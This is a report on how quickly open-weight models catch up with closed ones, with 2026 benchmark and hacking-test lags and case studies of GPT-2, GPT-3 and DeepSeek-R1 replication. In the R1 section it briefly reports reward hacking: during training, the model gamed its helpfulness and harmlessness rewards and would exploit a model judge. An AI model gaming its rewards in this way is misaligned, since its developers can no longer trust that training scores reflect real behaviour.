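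AISI and CAISI also tested the model together and reported a wide gap in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is uncertain because the institutes had to estimate it from this one benchmark.

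### Measurements from autumn 2026

Epoch AI also keeps a version of its index for hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that the best open model on this index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is the upper end of AISI's July range. It fits with the gap having reopened after the April jump, but Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

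*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest overall figures. Raschka used an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. For each open release, he counted the days since the first closed model with at least the same score became publicly available. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier lags at release were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

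An open model's lag is smallest at release, because it then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release and 93 days by 3 December. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. If it did, and no other open model overtook Kimi K3 before November, the open lag grew from 95 days to about 194 before Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The average over those months would be about 145 days, or nearly five months, even though neither model was much more than three months behind at release.

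*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, gives late-November scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests in that index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the additions, so the 18-point gap isn't comparable with older gaps. The article also cites a September estimate by Mozilla of a three- to six-month lag, and forecasts that the lag may grow to nine months as American rules on chips and defences against distillation tighten.

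Some of the newest tests show a smaller lead. In November, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relayed WIRED's account of two simulated break-ins designed by the testing company Vals. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. The lead was larger in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's. The OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's met 21.

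### Models that run on one graphics card

These lags are for the best open model of any size, and the largest need a server full of expensive processors. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 12 months for open models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

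### Why the figures differ

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. By that argument, an eight-month lead would allow a much longer pause than a three-month lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Measurements of the current lead also leave plenty of room for disagreement.

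| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, several benchmarks | 5 to 22 |
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models on one gaming card and the frontier | 6 to 12 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 3 |
| Spring 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Spring 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
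| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
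| December 2026 | Raschka | Best open model (Chinese) and the frontier | 3 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Best American open model and the frontier | 6 |

One reason for the spread is contamination. A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, or because its developer trained it heavily on similar ones. This is probably why the gap on private benchmarks is almost twice the gap on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs to fix, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark that tests rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

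Contamination can't explain all of this, because the private tests also differ in kind. PortBench may be harder, and a test that is too easy hides any gap. On 58 problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98%, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but the test was so easy that this is almost no evidence of who leads. Closed developers have had advantages on private tests too. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Testing a model on ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, through its developer's online interface exposed the questions to that developer. Both advantages would make closed models cross thresholds earlier and so exaggerate the gap.

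Hosting can also exaggerate the lead. An evaluator who doesn't want to send private questions to a Chinese company often rents an open model from a third party, which may run it with faults that are hard to detect. AISI used such providers and made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for them.

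Measuring the lead by when open and closed models first reach a given score is biased toward closed models. The first model to reach the score is often one that got lucky, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get lucky.

Models that companies withhold from the public bias the figures in the other direction. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable ones. Mythos Preview had a restricted release in April 2026, two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score about six months after that public release. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, Ergo's true lag was nearly eight months.

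The date of an open model is also ambiguous, since developers increasingly announce a model before they publish its weights. Meta took 96 days after announcing Llama 3.1 to publish its weights, according to @IT's account of RedMonk's analysis. This is longer than the 71-day lag Raschka finds for Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta was still training that model when it announced it.

Evaluators usually give each model the same amount of text to work with, regardless of cost. An attempt at one of AISI's long network attack tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model, so attackers using open models might be less far behind than the tests suggest.

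### Dates without causes

A lag can shrink because the follower speeds up or because the leader stops improving. When Llama 3.1 405B drew level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index in July 2024, the best closed score had not changed for a month, and it didn't change again until September. The index doesn't show whether the lag shrank because of this pause or because the follower learned something new. The lag also narrowed around January 2025, but the benchmark scores would be the same whether DeepSeek learned from published work, trained on a rival's outputs, or found the method on its own.

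When one closed company quickly matches another's model, the cause is often not diffusion. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and 23 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested a new model from scratch in that time, so it must already have been working on GPT-5.2.

These series also sort models by whether their weights are public, which reveals little about the help their developers had. Benchmark scores don't show whether a developer used free training software or wrote its own, or whether its processors were sponsored or paid for. Plentiful compute alone doesn't predict the order either. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and its best open model was 175 days behind at release, while Moonshot, which has to work around American restrictions on chips, was 64 days behind.

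## Case studies: how GPT-2 and GPT-3 were reproduced, 2019 to 2022

Two researchers, Toby Shevlane and Ben Cottier, questioned people who had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. They learned some of what those people had read, borrowed or got for free, which benchmark scores do not show.

### Students reproduce GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it for disinformation, so it published only a paper, some of the code and the smallest version, with 117 million parameters. It planned to release the larger versions in steps while it watched for misuse, an approach known as staged release.

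*The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023) describes how the plan fared, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. Training the largest version cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in rented compute, and the training text came from public web pages, so many research groups could in principle repeat the work. In May 2019, after about two months' work, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar family of models specialised in writing and detecting fake news. The team held back its largest text generator but, unlike OpenAI, released all the training code.

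Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to rebuild GPT-2 itself. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, from June 2019, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, although he had never worked with this type of model or with Google's AI chips. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". Google gave him free use of its chips, which he valued at about $43,000, and he spent 600 to 800 euros of his own. OpenAI's paper left out some training settings and did not explain how to feed in the text, so Leahy had to guess. His model was much weaker than OpenAI's, and Grover's lead author thought the main mistake was too little training data. Leahy had planned to publish the model, but a safety researcher persuaded him that doing so would undermine a useful norm of caution.

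Two master's students at Brown University came closer. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and put the weights online. The students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. Google again provided the compute for free, which they valued at about $50,000 for one training run. Their model predicted text slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest.

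The students could not find out how OpenAI had cleaned its text, and OpenAI's researchers did not answer their questions. They built their own dataset, OpenWebText, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Almost four years later, Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that it was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

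The students benefited from published methods, sponsored compute and open-source code. Judging by the interviews, they could hardly have worked so fast without Grover's code, since they changed little of it. Free compute seems to have mattered less than its value of about $500,000 suggests, because the students trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient team could have trained one for under $10,000, but that was his guess after the students had learned what works.

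Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious user could download a model about as good as the full GPT-2. The wait could have been shorter, but Hugging Face, Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which all trained similar models in 2019, held back their largest versions, some out of respect for OpenAI's policy and some to avoid bad publicity.

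The students' release also came only about two and a half months before OpenAI released its own full model in November. In the same month as the students' release, OpenAI said that it planned to release its largest version in a few months. When it did, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models. An employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought that successful replications had already made OpenAI's caution pointless.

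### Cottier's study of GPT-3

GPT-3 took over 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. When Shevlane finished his chapter on GPT-3 in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained the model, nobody had released an open equivalent. He attributes this mainly to scale, because few groups had both the hardware and the engineers to use it efficiently.

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covers nine models, including GPT-3. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if its developer used at least $10^{23}$ FLOP to train it to predict text and it uses all its parameters for every prediction. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Seven of the nine models meet this definition. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-alpha and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, used too little compute, but Cottier included them because they came close or were interesting for other reasons. He also surveyed all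 the models he could find up to September 2022 and identified 13 that met the definition.

Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He recorded each model's date, training compute, cost, team and publication decisions in a database. He warns on its front page that most cells will stay empty and that its sources are not always the most reliable. Where records were sparse, he estimated the value and gave a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

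DeepMind had a better model seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Naver, a Korean internet company, announced a model of similar size after a year, and Google trained PaLM, which clearly beat GPT-3, after about 18 months. None of them was trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. Meta was the first to publish a successful attempt at an exact copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
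|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M to $33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M to $2.3M) |
| Total compute cost, including experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M to $130M) | $6M ($4M to $10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's project to reproduce GPT-3 took only 78 days, including 33 days of training. It finished in January 2022, so about 17 of the 23 months between OpenAI's paper and Meta's must have passed before the work began. Meta's paper came out four months after training ended. The technical difficulty of reproducing GPT-3 therefore explains only part of OpenAI's lead, since Meta also had to decide that a copy was worth making.

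Meta's final training run cost about one-seventh as much as OpenAI's. Meta's chips could do 2.5 times as many operations per second, and Meta reported using 47% of their peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, these gains account for a saving of about 5.6 times. Shared software can explain only part of the higher percentage, because chips with more memory hold a bigger piece of the model, which can make them easier to keep busy. Cottier also doubts that all developers measure this percentage in the same way.

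Cottier calculated the totals in the table by assuming that a project spends two to five times as much on compute as its final run costs, so the totals are not separate evidence of falling costs. He based that assumption on his own judgement and one expert's opinion.

### Trading experience for money

Cottier also made a simple model of how a skilled team saves compute. The budget a team needs is

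$$B = \frac{K \, D}{U} \, c \, Q.$$

$Q$ is the number of operations in the final run, and $c$ is the price of one operation on a rented chip running at full speed. $U$ is the fraction of full speed the team achieves, $D$ is the fraction of the rental price the team pays, and $K$ is the ratio of total compute to the compute in the final run. For GPT-3's training compute, $cQ$ was about $0.8 million on the type of chip Meta used.

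A top laboratory would need about $1 million if it owned its chips ($D = 0.3$), used half their speed ($U = 0.5$) and spent as much on preparation as on the final run ($K = 2$). A less experienced team would need about $8.6 million if it rented chips at a discount ($D = 0.63$), used 30% of their speed and needed five times the final run's compute. Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 on $2 million. With $10 million, about four people could do it if they had two years of relevant full-time experience between them.

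The three practices affect different terms of the formula. Published settings lower $K$, because a team has fewer experiments to run. Training software raises $U$. A sponsor pays some or all of $B$, so a team with little experience can be wasteful. Settings alone seem to save little. Cottier estimated that publishing all of them saved 8% (1% to 20%) of the compute needed to replicate a GPT-3-like model.

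EleutherAI did much better than the inexperienced team in this example. It ran its chips at about 38% of their top speed and used a third of its compute for preparation. Stella Biderman, one of the main contributors, explained that the group had already trained several smaller models, had talked to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably been a bit lucky. So some of the help came through conversations, which are rarely recorded in papers or code.

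### Why compute and engineers were the main obstacles

Cottier ranks getting access to compute as the largest obstacle for developers who followed GPT-3, and acquiring machine learning and engineering skill as the second largest. Every successful team had about $1 million to $10 million to spend on compute. He estimates that compute made up 87% (64% to 98%) of the combined cost of compute and salaries. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on far less text. Its developers may have run out of money, but a lack of time or a technical failure would explain this equally well.

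Cottier accepts that salaries understate the importance of engineers, because a team that has never trained a large model cannot simply hire people who have. All the laboratories that succeeded had teams of at least ten, except possibly the one behind BLOOM, an open model that hundreds of volunteers helped to build with French public money. About 40% (15% to 60%) of a typical team worked on infrastructure. One researcher told him that universities mainly lacked engineers who could write code to distribute the work over many chips, which is a different skill from the one a doctorate teaches.

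Data and ideas held followers back much less. Producing GPT-3's raw dataset would have cost about $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million), roughly a thirtieth of the total compute cost of an average project. The main ideas were public, because the developers of all nine models published their architecture, settings and details of the training process. But a follower still could not train the model without $5 million.

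Published ideas helped other developers reproduce GPT-3. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have taken six months (1 to 18) to discover the same thing. Publication can also reduce the compute needed. In March 2022 DeepMind published the scaling rules behind its Chinchilla model, which showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Cottier estimates that a team following these rules could match GPT-3 with a third of the compute, so the paper helped such a team as much as a sponsor that tripled its compute. He judged that EleutherAI had become capable of matching GPT-3 this way by December 2022.

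His estimates of the delays at EleutherAI and Meta also suggest that details matter most to small teams:

- Copying GPT-3's published settings shortened EleutherAI's project by one month (zero to three).
- The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six) and Meta by two weeks (one to six).
- The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (one to ten).

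Google and DeepMind already had the processors, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they were delayed by not knowing how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. They learned both from GPT-3, and he did not think that anything else OpenAI published about it had a significant effect on them.

### How publicity came first in the ranking

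Cottier separates obstacles from accelerators, which he defines as things that a developer could do without but that made the work easier or more likely. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, compute sponsorship second and open-source training tools third.

OpenAI did not seek attention for GPT-3 at first. An employee told Shevlane that the company had tried to release "a really big, dull paper". It held the paper back for some months, then published it in May 2020 without the usual blog post. In June it offered access to the model through an API, and in July early users began to post examples online. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak for about six weeks after the paper came out, and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets and found that the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working software. The paper had already described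 the method, but these demonstrations persuaded far more people that it was worth copying.

The evidence for the importance of sponsored compute comes from two projects. EleutherAI had free processors from CoreWeave, and BLOOM had a public grant of about 3 million euros to use a French supercomputer. Cottier says that sponsorship was the most important factor for developers with few resources, but only helped them catch up with where the leaders had been in 2020. He thinks it is less likely to matter for developers at the frontier, unless a government supports a serious contender. Open-source tools were more widely used, with Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BLOOM all using Megatron-LM, but they reduced the cost of compute only a little.

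Cottier's ranking does not measure the factors in a common unit. He estimated how many months GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, but made no similar estimate for sponsorship, which may have determined whether EleutherAI could train its model at all. He was also least certain about the factor he ranked first, because he was very unsure whether the excitement had strongly influenced leading developers' decisions.

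### How early GPT-3 was

To work out how much GPT-3 sped up other developers, Cottier first asked when experts would have expected a model of its size. He combined three answers.

| Method | Months GPT-3 was early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute before GPT-3 | 25 | 30% |
| The upper edge of that growth trend | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 10.9 months, which Cottier reports as 11 (5 to 17). The upper-edge method accounts for the largest models always using much more compute than the average one. Models about ten times above the trend were common, and the trend would have come within a factor of ten of GPT-3 by July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier gave this method the most weight because it best fits the question, although it was the less rigorous of the two compute methods.

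The 25-month figure is an average of five trend lines, which put GPT-3 between 9 and 75 months early. Cottier left the 75-month result out when he calculated the uncertainty but kept it in the average. Without it, the 25 months would fall to about 19, and the overall estimate of how early GPT-3 was would fall from 11 months to about 9. That estimate depends more on how the three methods are weighted than on any one trend line, and with equal weights it would be 13 months.

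Cottier then considered what this meant for DeepMind and Google. Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead DeepMind's work on Gopher, told him the company had already begun to scale up language models, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved others forward by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, called it impressive but not surprising. Interest in large language models had also been growing since 2018. Cottier lowered his estimate from 11 months to six and widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months, because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans.

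The six-month estimate is therefore a judgement, based first on a trend and then on three conversations. Cottier uses the same number for the time another developer would have needed to discover GPT-3 independently, so neither estimate is evidence for the other. He also could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the published paper and the publicity that followed it. The estimate is best read as the value of knowing that GPT-3 existed and worked, which a developer can reveal without publishing settings or code.

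### The diffusion cascade

Outsiders reproduced GPT-3, which OpenAI kept closed, by building on a series of releases, none of which was enough on its own. This process is called a diffusion cascade, and the accelerators that Cottier ranked explain only part of it. OpenAI had not released its training software, so Nvidia's researchers published their own code and explained how it worked. Others used the code to train their own models, and some of them released papers, data and smaller models that made the next project easier.

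Cottier scored four parts of the cascade from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up diffusion:

| Part of the cascade | Score | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source training tools | 5 | They contain much of what engineers know about training large models, and several of the projects used them extensively |
| Details accumulated across papers | 4 | Each developer decides separately what to publish, so the gaps gradually fill |
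| Open smaller models | 3 | They show exactly how to build the design, but papers already gave most of it, and a team must still train the full model from scratch |
| Open datasets | 3 | Collecting and cleaning web text takes considerable effort, which a shared dataset saves |

These scores rank only the parts of the cascade, not publicity or sponsored compute, so a 5 for tools does not mean tools rank above either of those.

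The scores also don't settle whether tools matter more than published methods. Elsewhere in the study, Cottier writes that training code, datasets and trained models had less effect than algorithmic insights and implementation details. When he lists what developers should be most careful about publishing, he puts insights first and software tools fourth. This is consistent with the scores if a general tool such as Megatron-LM helped more than any one model's training code, and if most of the insights were already public when the tools appeared. But a reader who relied only on the scores would wrongly rank tools above a new idea that nobody else has.

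### Weaknesses of the study

Cottier acknowledges that he generalised from a few cases in one narrow field, that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, and that much of his reasoning rests on intuition. Reviewers inside and outside his organisation commented on drafts, but nobody checked every step.

The choice of cases also limits what the study can show about obstacles. Seven of the nine are successes, so the database contains little about teams that wanted to build a GPT-3-like model but gave up or never started. It also omits models that nobody announced. One reader guessed that Anthropic, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, had matched it internally by mid-2021, about a year after the paper. If so, staff who changed employers spread GPT-3's capabilities faster than Meta's replication did, and Cottier did not study that route.

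EleutherAI's failure to reach GPT-3's size is uncertain evidence for Cottier's view that compute was the main obstacle. Sid Black, the largest contributor, told Cottier that compute became the bottleneck and that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more processors. But he later put the chance that the group had the necessary talent at 40% to 50%, which made a lack of talent about as likely as not to have stopped the project. The costs of the other projects also support the argument for compute, but they cover only successful teams and so don't show what stopped the others.

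The quick spread of image generators was a more serious challenge. Within months of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, much smaller developers had similar systems, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. A reader asked whether GPT-3 was unusually hard to copy. Cottier replied that training Stable Diffusion took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, on chips up to six times as efficient, so it may have been about 36 times cheaper. Another commenter's cost figures, $300,000 for Stable Diffusion and $5 million for GPT-3, make it about 17 times cheaper. Either ratio supports his view that expensive compute slows the spread of capabilities. But the comparison also means that 23 months was not a typical lead even in 2022, and that a cheaper model with equally public methods would have spread much sooner.

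Cottier had counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, just within his limit. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. The first successful replication therefore took longer than 23 months, if anyone achieved one, and the seven-fold fall in cost compares GPT-3 with a weaker model. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, appeared in August 2022, about 26 months after the GPT-3 paper, but it had a different design and researchers had to apply for the weights.

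### What happened to his forecasts

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language model developers would publish less than before. OpenAI did so within months, in its GPT-4 report. He was 65% confident that Google would open-source fewer of its best models, and Google has since not released the weights of its strongest Gemini models.

He also expected models at GPT-3's level to spread faster as chips, algorithms and open tools improved. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes an extreme example with an older model. Anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 on a rented eight-chip server, using free code by the researcher Andrej Karpathy and an open dataset. Karpathy estimated that training the smallest GPT-3 would cost about $2,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that the Brown students copied was much larger, about 12 times the size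 of the smallest GPT-2 and about four times the size of the smallest GPT-3.

Cottier's expectation that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3 was less accurate. Training became more expensive, as he predicted, but followers took less time. On Epoch AI's index, an open model matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores after about four. Matching scores is easier than replicating a model in Cottier's sense, but OPT-175B still did not fully match GPT-3 after 23 months. Developers of the later models could also train on the leading models' outputs, a method his study left out.

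## Case studies: how reasoning models spread, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the method behind it. Four months later, DeepSeek released a similar model and published its method. Comparing what rivals did after each release gives some idea of how much a published method helps them. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek also released its model's weights.

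### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually start from an ordinary language model, called the base model, and train it further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and the training changes the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. People have to supply problems with checkable answers but don't have to write out solutions.

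DeepSeek uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case. Answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, which GRPO compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one step can change the model. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never gets right, because no answer differs from the average. GRPO saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need the second model of similar size that PPO, the older standard algorithm, uses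 to judge the answers.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1-preview with many scores but almost no description of the method. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. It did not disclose the base model, algorithm, rewards or problems it had used. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning.

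Rivals had some earlier clues. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point to an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for its reasoning steps and to the company's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. They add that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation when answering.

According to Epoch AI, several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of one, QwQ-32B, before the end of 2024. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic either needed little more than the knowledge that the method worked or had nearly developed it already.

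### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, using only reinforcement learning. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers, code that passed its tests, and use of the required format. DeepSeek did not use another model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training learns to exploit such a judge. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each (about 5.3 million in all), R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

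R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in further stages:

1. It collected thousands of correct and readable R1-Zero solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a natural style, and trained the base model to imitate them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled answers from the result and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of them.
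4. It ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Rewards for being helpful and harmless came in only during the last 400, because the model began to game them if the training went on for longer.

The base model's design was also public. It includes multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed version of what the model has already read (*DeepSeek*, 2025).

DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, and it published some training details only months after the model. In May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues) still listed the data and the settings of the training stages as undisclosed. A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper followed that September. It gave the training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and clarified what kinds of data DeepSeek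 had used. The expanded paper now gives learning rates, batch sizes and the number of problems of each type, including 26,000 in mathematics. Rivals who started in January had to work out much of this themselves. Academics could examine R1's reasoning but not o1's. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found R1's behaviour hard to explain without knowing the exact training data.

DeepSeek estimated that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at $2 each. The two reinforcement learning runs took 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, less than 12 days in total. The estimate excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model and the base model, which cost about $6 million.

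### How close R1 came to o1

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1, version of 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 85.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | not given | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | not given | 61.7 | 53.3 |

In mathematics, R1 was far ahead of o1-preview and level with the December version of o1. It was behind both on science questions, and well behind the December version on factual recall. DeepSeek copied the December version's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

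The 4.3-month lead runs from o1-preview to R1, but R1 came only 34 days after the December version of o1. The longer figure is more reasonable because OpenAI reported a score of 74.4% on AIME for an unreleased o1 in September. It had probably finished developing that model earlier, so the real lead may have been even longer. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks into one score and found that R1 was initially 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

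Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and guesses $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little compute. By the simple lead formula, a tenfold gap should take a year to close if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Closing it in 4.3 months would require algorithms about four times as efficient as OpenAI's. DeepSeek may have had them, but the estimate for o1 could also be too high, and the mathematics scores overstate the general ability of a model whose training focused on such problems.

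### Reproductions of R1

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had not released. Its progress report *Open-R1*, from two weeks after R1's release, lists several small demonstrations by others. TinyZero reproduced the way R1-Zero learns to stop and recheck its work, using a three-billion-parameter model and less than $30. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology saw reasoning emerge in a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The report also mentions Sky-T1, a fairly early attempt to copy o1's style of reasoning, which cost under $450 to train.

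Matching DeepSeek's scores took longer. DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 47% on AIME. In March 2025, *DAPO* (2025) reported that ByteDance had reached 50% with the same kind of model in half the training steps. A month later, *SRPO* (2025) reported another run at 50%, with a slightly better coding score than DeepSeek's. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point gap is about one problem. These runs show that other labs could make the method work, but not that ByteDance's version was better.

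ByteDance also tested GRPO as published, without its own improvements, and scored 30%, 17 points below DeepSeek. Filtering out overlong answers added six points, and several other changes added more, including skipping questions that the model always or never got right. The 17-point gap roughly measures what the public description still left out in March 2025, though some of it could come from DeepSeek's unpublished data and some from ByteDance's choices in its plain version.

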